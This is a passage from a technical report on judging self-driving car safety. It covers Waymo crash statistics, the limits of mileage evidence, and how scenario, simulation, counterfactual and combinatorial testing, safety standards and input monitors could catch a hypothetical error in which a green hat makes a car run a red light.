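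Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone.

### Old miles, new software

The rule of three assumes that the same system drove all the miles under the same conditions. Koopman points out that every software update or change in the surroundings may make earlier experience less relevant. If a company drives four million miles a week and replaces its driving model every eight weeks, each version covers 32 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound on that version's fatal crash rate is about nine per 100 million miles, roughly eight times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

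That is too strict if an update changes only part of the software or if the developer has tested the new version thoroughly. Waymo combines all versions in its statistics and argues that splitting the miles by version would make the comparison too imprecise. It relies on a separate safety review for each new release. The combined statistics are a reasonable measure of the fleet's record so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next version, because a retrained model could learn a shortcut that the previous one lacked.

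A reply to Koopman in the same thread, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage is too low to support its claim even when miles driven by earlier versions of the system count in full, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

Conditions on the road can also distort comparisons between software versions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, split the expected squared error of a simple average over n recorded scenes into two parts:

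error = Δ² + σ²/n

Δ is the difference in performance that comes only from meeting a different mix of situations, and σ² measures how much results vary from scene to scene. More driving shrinks the σ² term but not the Δ term. A new version that happened to meet fewer aggressive drivers would look better however many miles it covered.

They correct for this by reweighting the old scenes. If drivers cut in twice as often in the new conditions, each old scene in which a driver cuts in counts double. The method needs at least some old examples of every situation that matters in the new conditions, because reweighting can't add scenes that the cars never recorded.

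### Evidence from new cities

Driving in a new city tests whether a system's good record carries over. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the rule of three, or its version for one or two events, to Waymo's serious-injury crashes.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | Waymo's serious-injury crashes | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
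|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 and 1.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 and 6.71 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 and 2.49 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 and 3.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 and 6.44 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but the upper bound on its crash rate there is above the human rate. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over the same distance, and would have had none 15% of the time by chance. The evidence is much stronger for injuries of any severity, where Waymo had about seven crashes and human drivers would have had about 56.

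Early figures from a new city can mislead in either direction. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin up to the end of 2024 was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that result was based on two crashes. With data from 21 million miles, Waymo's injury rate there is 84% lower than that of human drivers.

Developers of end-to-end models, such as the British company Wayve, argue that a model trained on varied driving learns general skills and needs relatively little data from a new place. Waymo's results in Austin and Atlanta are encouraging but can't confirm this, because they reflect a whole operation, including maps, remote staff and data the company collected locally, such as pictures of Austin's horizontal traffic lights.

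A direct test would run the same model in a new city before and after it received local data, and measure how much data it needed to match its performance in its home city. No known public comparison of this kind uses crash rates. In simulation, Cultrera and colleagues' two-stage model committed far more traffic-light violations in a new town with new weather, but it was a small research model with little training data by commercial standards.

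Even if a car drove well in a new city, that would be limited evidence about the hat. Driving in Atlanta mostly requires skills the car has already practised in Phoenix, such as staying in its lane and yielding to pedestrians. A shortcut learned in Phoenix could carry over as easily as those skills.

### Many rare failures add up

Suppose a driving system has 10,000 different faults, and each causes a failure once per 100 million miles. The rates add up:

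10,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/10,000

The car therefore fails in some way about every 10,000 miles, although each fault is as rare as a road death. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, so to fit that record, no more than about one failure in 150 could end in an injury.

Fixing the faults one at a time improves reliability slowly. Removing 100 of them raises the average distance between failures from 10,000 miles to 10,101. The gain from fixing every fault engineers find depends on how the risk is spread. The table compares two invented systems with the same overall failure rate, each driving 271 million miles.

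| | 10,000 faults, each causing one failure per 100 million miles | 1,000,000 faults, each causing one failure per 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failures | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Share of faults that appear at least once | 93% | 2.7% |
| Average distance after fixing every fault that appeared | 151,000 miles | 10,300 miles |

Both systems would have the same total number of failures, but a company could tell which one it has by how often faults repeat. The number of faults that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of failures, estimates the chance that the next failure will come from a new fault. This Good–Turing estimate would be about 7% for the first system and 97% for the second.

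The number of faults depends on what counts as the same fault. Mistaking a green hat, a green umbrella and a green balloon for signals to go could be three faults or one. If the model has learned that any green patch at head height means "go", one fix could remove all three. If engineers only add pictures of hats to the training data, the car may still misread the umbrella.

### Can fixes keep up?

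In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects driving to resemble the second system. He compares rare events to lottery prizes. Someone who learned the odds from a million Powerball tickets would probably never see a grand prize, though it matters more than all the small ones. He also stresses new combinations of ordinary things. At a stop sign on a fixed pole, a driver should stop and then go, even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole or sign. If a worker is holding a similar sign, the driver should wait until the worker turns it.

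In one of his examples, his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. This single gap in the data affected detection of people in both raincoats and high-visibility vests, so the right data might have fixed both problems.

Koopman doubts that such fixes will work reliably. He points to a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and speculates that end-to-end training makes bad behavior hard to remove. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed lanes fits that view but doesn't confirm it. He thinks companies are easily a decade away from catching enough rare cases, if they can do it at all.

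His definition of an edge case makes part of this argument hard to test. He calls any situation that the training data under-represent an edge case, and holds that every mistake without an equipment defect is one by definition. Counting failures therefore can't show whether edge cases are the main problem, though measuring the share that come from new faults could.

Scores on machine-learning benchmarks are a poor guide to this kind of reliability, because they measure average performance. A well-known test of handwritten digits has 10,000 images, so by the rule of three, even a perfect score can't show an error rate below about three in 10,000. Human driving, by comparison, results in about one death per 100 million miles, which is more than three million hours of driving at 30 mph.

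However, the comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts every wrong label for the model but only deaths for human drivers. Human drivers constantly make small mistakes and usually correct them, and a car can correct its mistakes too. Waymo's record shows that a learned driving system, supported by maps, checks and remote staff, can be much more reliable on the road than a score on still images would suggest.

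Koopman attributes that reliability partly to remote staff. He describes current robotaxis as a combination of computer and human driver, in which people supply the common sense for rare cases, sometimes by deciding whether a light is red. Staff can help this way only if the car requests it, and learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If a car mistook a hat for a clear green light, nothing would trigger a request.

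The main disagreement is about how many kinds of faults each fix can remove. Better general features removed many faults in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests, but language pretraining did not prevent SimLingo's failures in Fail2Drive. Crash rates alone can't settle this, because a fleet can improve quickly at common hazards without fixing its rarest faults.

### Where a hat error could hide

Suppose a pedestrian in a green hat stands near a car's red light once per million miles, the car runs the light because of the hat in 1% of those encounters, and one in ten of those errors injures someone. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's fleet would be expected to have made about three such errors and caused 0.27 injury crashes. The chance that nobody had been hurt would be 76%.

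If the hat made the car go every time, the same fleet would have made 271 errors and had about 27 extra injury crashes. Its total injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 210, still 79% below the human benchmark. However, most of those 27 crashes would probably have been collisions with cross traffic, and Waymo's cars have had only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The record is therefore evidence against a hat error this common and this harmful, but a fault that needs a hat, glare and a hidden lamp together could easily have gone unnoticed.

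Finding such a fault in a track test would not change Waymo's crash rate either, because its 183 injury crashes already include any that the green-hat error caused.

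## Which test regimes would catch the green hat

In the green hat error, a car waiting at a red light moves off because of a green garment, but only when the light is hard to see. To catch this, a test needs the garment, the red light and the poor view in the same scene. It also needs to score whether the car crosses the stop line, and to include enough repeats to reveal an error that may occur in only a few such scenes out of a hundred.

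| Regime | What it needs | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | An author who thinks of the hat | The error, once the catalogue has an entry for it | Cues that nobody has written down |
| Random simulation | A simulator that varies clothing and glare | Errors in fairly common scenes | Rare combinations, without tens of thousands of runs |
| Search for failures | A score for how close the car came to crossing the line | Errors that build up gradually as the scene changes | Errors that start abruptly, and details the search can't vary |
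| Counterfactual pairs | Recorded scenes and editing software | Whether the garment's colour changed the plan | What happens after the car's first movement |
| Track tests | A car, real hats and low sun | Effects of real cloth and glare | Errors rarer than about one in ten, with 30 runs |
| Supervised road driving | Safety drivers and a great many miles | Errors that nobody imagined | Nearly all hat errors, because the scene is so rare |
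| Replay of fleet data | Stored camera images and a way to search them | Wrong plans in real scenes | Scenes the fleet never recorded |

### Waiting for the hat to turn up

Supervised road driving can expose the error even if nobody has thought of the hat, but it takes a very long time. Suppose again that a pedestrian in a green hat stands near a car's red light once per million miles. If the lamp is hard to see in one of 20 such encounters, and the car moves off in one of ten of those, the error happens once per 200 million miles. A hundred test cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need 40 years to drive that far. When the error did happen, the safety driver would probably brake in time, and whoever reviewed the log would still have to notice the hat.

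Replay makes better use of miles that a fleet has already driven. Engineers search the stored recordings for a scene, run the current model on it and check the planned path. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) mentions a data set that Waymo's researchers built by searching millions of miles of driving for situations that make up less than 0.03% of it. On the assumptions above, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would contain about 14 scenes with a green hat, a red light and a poor view. If the model planned to wait in all 14, its true error rate in such scenes could still be as high as 19%. The same recordings contain far more scenes with poorly visible red lights and pedestrians in other clothes, which are good material for edited pairs.

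Random simulation is faster than driving, but green hats will still be rare if the simulator copies real frequencies. If green headgear appears in 2% of simulated junction scenes, the lamp is red in half and the view is poor in 5%, one scene in 2,000 has all three. If the system makes an error in one of ten such scenes, engineers would need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A large company could do that in days. It would be harder to build a simulator that varies clothing and renders glare realistically, and few test programs have had reason to do so. Road layouts are also hard to cover by random selection, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it "clearly unlikely" that randomly chosen routes will cover roundabouts well enough.

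A test's scoring can also miss the error. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving models, originally scored planned paths on criteria that included collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving direction and comfort, but not obeying traffic lights. Its second version added traffic lights. Sural and Rajkumar used the original score and cut the number of plans that scored zero from 653 to 340, out of 12,146 scenes. Under that score, crossing an empty junction on red would not by itself have given a plan a zero.

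### Looking for failures on purpose

A scenario catalogue can be very effective within its own categories. Li and colleagues found that their targeted tests at junctions and merges exposed hazards that CARLA's standard benchmark missed. But they describe each scene by the positions and speeds of up to three vehicles, the road layout and the signals. This description omits pedestrians' clothes, so no amount of testing within it would produce the green hat. Fail2Drive's catalogue includes misleading objects because its designers anticipated them.

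Search-based testing replaces the fixed list with a program that searches for failures. Lu and colleagues explain in their work on traffic-light detectors that such programs describe a scenario with variables, such as vehicle speed and fog density, and adjust them until the car breaks a safety requirement. To test for the green hat, engineers could have the program vary the hat's hue, its height and the angle of the sun. The program could score each scenario by how far short of the stop line the planned path ends.

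Suppose the line is one metre ahead. With a grey hat, the model plans to stay put, so the score is 1. If a slightly greener hat makes it plan to creep forward 20 centimetres, the score falls to 0.8, and the program keeps making the hat greener. If the planned path stays at zero until the hat reaches a certain green and then jumps to eight metres, the score doesn't show the program which changes to try, and it does no better than guessing. Developers can partly avoid this by scoring the model's internal probability of "go", which may rise well before the path changes. Outside testers usually have no access to that number.

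The evidence on search is mixed. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, includes two relevant studies of driving software. Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) found 78% more distinct critical scenarios with a search that learned as it went than with an ordinary evolutionary search. Klück and colleagues (2023) found that covering every combination of three values revealed all the types of fault in their list, while search and random testing did not do so in every experiment.

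The two methods also work together. Tuncali and colleagues, in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), used systematic combinations to cover discrete settings, such as colours, and search to explore continuous ones. For the hat, a tester would first cover combinations of garments and lamp states, then search over the position of the sun.

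### Covering pairs, triples and more

A short list of settings already produces many cases. Six garment colours, four pedestrian positions, three lamp states, three levels of visibility, three types of garment, and day or night make

6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,296

A covering array is a smaller set of cases that still includes every pair of values, or every triple. Six colours and four positions make 24 pairs, and each case contains only one, so covering every pair takes at least 24 cases. Covering every triple takes at least 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 cases.

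The hat error occurs only when the garment is green, the lamp is red and the view is poor. A 24-case design pairs each colour with each position exactly once, so green appears in four cases. Lamp state and visibility have nine combinations, so at least five never occur with green. The table shows the probability that a design includes the required combination, assuming values are combined at random. The last column applies if the error also requires the garment to be a hat rather than, for example, a scarf or jacket.

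| Test design | Green, red lamp, poor view | The same three and a hat |
|---|---|---|
| 24 random cases | 36% | 14% |
| 24 cases that cover every pair | 44% at most | 15% at most |
| 72 random cases | 74% | 36% |
| 72 cases that cover every triple | 100% | 44% at most |
| All 1,296 cases | 100% | 100% |

Full coverage of pairs is therefore hardly better than luck at producing this triple. Some measures of test quality don't count triples at all. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated driving tests with a weighted sum of the single values and pairs it contains:

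coverage = α × (coverage of single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

A test set could reach 100% on such a score without once showing a green garment beside a red lamp in poor view.

Engineers who already suspect the interaction can guarantee that it is tested with few cases. If they treat lamp state and visibility as one setting with nine values, covering every pair of setting values takes at least 6 × 9 = 54 cases, and those cases must include green with a red lamp in poor view. Running all 1,296 combinations in a simulator is also feasible, taking about 22 hours at one minute per run. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical with realistic numbers of settings, because twenty settings with four values each have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

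NIST's researchers argue that testers don't need to try every combination of factors, because nearly all known software failures involve six factors or fewer. They give the example of a fatal crash in which a car failed to respond to a truck. The crash involved four factors: the truck's white color, the bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The argument is more convincing for ordinary software, where a fault is often in a condition that a programmer wrote, than for a neural network, whose response to a scene can depend on thousands of pixels that no tester has listed as factors.

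In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much testing one change at a time misses in neural networks, although not in driving. They asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about photographs, and degraded the photograph, the wording of the question or both. In one case, the answer stayed "Black" after either a slight blur or a few misread letters in the question, but the two together changed it to "Brown". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family answered some questions correctly after each of 40 single changes. Between 26% and 29% of those questions had a wrong or unusable answer in at least one of 400 combinations, even though fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed.

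Testing the most severe combinations still missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at some milder setting. In the hat case, if glare hides the lamp completely, a cautious rule for missing lights may keep the car at the line. But the software still reads a half-visible lamp, and may read it wrongly. A test that used only the worst glare could therefore miss the error.

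A test that includes the combination can still miss the error. If the car errs in one of ten such scenes, a single run has a 90% chance of showing no error.

### A test for the hat

A practical test could start with fleet recordings of cars waiting at red lights where the lamp is visible but hard to read. Engineers would choose 300 scenes at different junctions, each with a pedestrian in a grey hat at the kerb. They would use earlier frames or the signal's records to confirm that the lamp was red, since glare may mislead people as well as the model. They would then recolour the hat green throughout each recording and note whether the model's decision changes from "wait" to "go".

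The purple hat, the repeated original and the lamp turned green serve as controls, for the reasons given in the discussion of edited images. The hypothesis also concerns visibility, so it needs a second comparison that uses the same hats and a lamp that the engineers have made easy to read. The results fit the suspected error if the green hat causes nine departures and the purple hat causes one when the lamp is hard to read, and neither hat causes any when it is easy to read. If both hats also cause departures when the lamp is easy to read, the model has a different and probably worse problem.

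A car that drives off on red because of a purple hat is as dangerous as one that does so because of a green hat. To assess safety, engineers should count every departure on red. To find out whether colour matters, they should compare the scenes where only one of the hats changed the decision. In the earlier example, only the green hat did so in 10 scenes and only the purple hat in 4. If colour made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time, so the example is weak evidence that colour matters. In a test three times as large, a split in the same proportions, 30 against 12, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

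Engineers should then put every wrong plan, and a random sample of the correct ones, through a closed-loop test. They can rebuild the scene in a simulator from the recorded images and run it perhaps 20 times with each hat, letting the car's view change as it moves. Some runs should start with the car already creeping forward. A few dozen runs on a track in low sun, with a real green hat, would test whether the editing software caused the effect.

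A reasonable pass mark is no departures on red in the 300 pairs. By the rule of three, a pass would mean a true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One departure would raise that bound to 1.6%. A system that errs in one scene out of 1,000 would still pass 74% of the time, and ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 pairs.

The pairs must also be independent. Ten near-identical frames from each of 30 junctions would make 300 pairs, but if the model responded the same way to all ten frames from a junction, the bound would be close to 10%.

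A limit of 1% is stricter than it may sound because it applies only in a rare scene. If a green hat, a red light and a poor view coincide once per 20 million miles, an error in 1% of such scenes would happen once per 2 billion miles. Showing by driving that the error is this rare would take 6 billion miles without it, about 22 times Waymo's total. The test's advantage over driving depends on the assumptions that the scene's estimated frequency is right and that edited hats resemble real ones. The track runs check only the second assumption.

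### What standards and rules require

The hat error falls within the scope of ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. It directs developers to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones they don't yet know about, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A green hat in glare would be one such condition, but the developer has to discover it.

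UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite it as an example of a standard that sets objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. Their safety case templates use "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its car waits at red lights and offers a million simulated junctions as evidence. Defeaters would reveal the gap in this evidence only if a reviewer thought to object that none of the junctions had a misleading green object beside a poorly visible lamp. The developer would then need something like the 300-pair test to answer the objection.

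The first global regulations for fully automated driving take a similar approach. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The proposal for one of them requires "multi-pillar" validation, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, maintain a safety management system, document a safety case and monitor their cars in service. *ADS* also reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

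In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which covers the UN rules, the European Commission proposes judging test coverage by the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the type of scenario, the rules of the road, and how these four depend on each other. The list doesn't mention irrelevant objects, although a tester could include clothing under the environment. Another proposal of April 2026, from the engineering body SAE International, would let assessors name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, including variations on existing ones, so an assessor could ask for a test with the green hat (GlobalAutoRegs has the proposal's text).

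The preamble to the EU's regulation for approving fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, provides for scenario parameters, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results, and reports on cars in use. These also concern traffic scenarios and general hazards, not particular misleading cues.

The United States has no federal approval test for driving software. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft UN regulation in January 2026, including how it might relate to future domestic action. That year it also sought a three-year renewal of its crash-reporting requirements, which provide information only after a crash.

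In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers. The UN rules use nearly the same phrase, and the British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) says that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this standard. A careful driver would not set off because of a hat, so the error would clearly fall short of the standard in that scene. It is harder to decide whether one rare error makes a whole system less safe than such a driver.

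No known provision in these standards and rules requires developers to test how irrelevant cues affect the car. Broad objectives have an advantage over a fixed list of forbidden errors, which would soon be out of date and which developers could train their models to pass. The standards and rules could keep broad objectives and still require each safety case to report how often irrelevant changes alter the car's decisions, along with the sample size and the method for choosing the changes.

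### Monitors for unfamiliar input

If testing misses the error, software in the car might still notice that the scene is unusual. A monitor for unfamiliar input turns each camera image x into a list of numbers, F(x), and estimates how common such lists were in the training data. It raises an alarm if

log p(F(x)) < t

where p is the estimated density and t is a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more ordinary ones.

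Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared many such monitors on street images. They set each threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. The best monitor used features from Grounding DINO, a large pretrained vision model. It missed 16% of images with real hazards on the road and 2% of those with artificially inserted objects. Seven older methods missed between 43% and 97% of the real hazards. In tests on weather, the best monitor caught every image with dense artificial fog but missed about a third of those taken in real rain.

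Even with the best figures, the monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose a car meets the hat in poor view at one red light in 100,000, and the monitor checks one image per stop. It would flag about 5,000 ordinary stops for each time the hat appeared, and it might still miss the hat. If every alarm went to a remote worker, one stop in 20 would need human help, and such requests can pile up, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. More practically, the car could wait for a clearer reading of the lamp, which would usually take a second or two.

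A more basic problem is that a green hat is an ordinary object and may not look unfamiliar. At 12 metres, a hat fills roughly 0.05% of a two-megapixel image, so it may barely change a description of the whole scene. A perfect estimate of p would reflect that a green hat beside a red light is a rare combination, but countless harmless combinations are also rare, such as a yellow umbrella beside a blue van, so an alarm for every rare combination would go off constantly.

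A monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes can also miss misleading ones. Hodge and colleagues distinguish gaps in the training data from regions where the data were adequate but the model learned the wrong thing. A shortcut belongs to the second group. If the training data contained thousands of green patches at crossings, a scene with another one may look especially familiar, and the monitor will approve an image that misleads the planner.

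Keser and colleagues found some connection between unfamiliar images and errors. They trained a network to label each part of a street scene, then tested it on a different collection of images, from Indian roads. When they kept only the quarter of images that their monitor rated most familiar, the network's overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Many errors remained, even with three quarters of the images set aside.

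A monitor based on the meaning of the scene might do better. It could prompt a vision-language model with "Which lamp controls this lane, and what colour is it?" The answer would be useful even if nothing in the scene were strange. Keser and colleagues used only the image features of their models, not the language capabilities. There is no known published detection rate for a language-based monitor in scenes like the green hat. A vision-language model can also describe lights that aren't there, and glare could mislead it in the same way as the driving model.

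For this error, checking the car's behaviour looks more promising than checking for strange objects. Bloomfield and colleagues' monitor design has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. A behaviour guard could keep the car stopped until an independent detector had found a green lamp at the mapped position for, say, half a second. It would do this whether the misleading cue was a hat, an umbrella or something unforeseen. But it would delay the car at some real green lights in glare, and it can fail if both detectors make the same mistake.

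### Cues that nobody has listed

A developer has to suspect hats before testing for them, and a car that passes the test may still respond to balloons, shop awnings or the reflection of a pharmacy sign.

Testers can weaken this objection by sampling cues instead of listing them. A program could pick a random object other than a signal in each waiting scene and change its colour, brightness, pattern or position, or remove it. Zero departures in 3,000 such edits would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the average departure rate across all the edits the program can make. That average includes cues that no engineer named, but the departure rate for any single cue could be much higher. If the program recolours a hat green in only three of the 3,000 edits, a model that responds to a green hat one time in three has a 30% chance of passing all three.

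Random sampling and targeted tests therefore complement each other, and past failures are a good source of targets. With only 25 further tests per question, Wan and Wang found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions using covering arrays, 65% to 68% using the most severe combinations, and about 80% by ordering tests according to what had made other models fail. Driving developers could begin with the moon, the flags and the purple street lamps that have caused errors in earlier cars, along with any cues found by searching the model's own decisions.

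Engineers can also test the true cue by hiding the lamp in a scene where the car would normally go and leaving everything else in place. If the model still plans to cross the line, something other than the lamp is enough to make it go, and they can remove parts of the scene until the plan changes. If the scene contains another green patch, this would expose a dependence on green patches without anyone having to guess it beforehand. Some decisions to go would be legitimate, for example if the model also uses earlier frames that show the green light, so engineers must hide the lamp from the start of the recording.

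These methods can estimate the chance of error within a stated range of changes, which a list of passed scenarios can't do. None of them can prove that no misleading cue remains. People still have to choose the range, and they should include testers who didn't build the system, because developers tend to test for mistakes they have already thought of.
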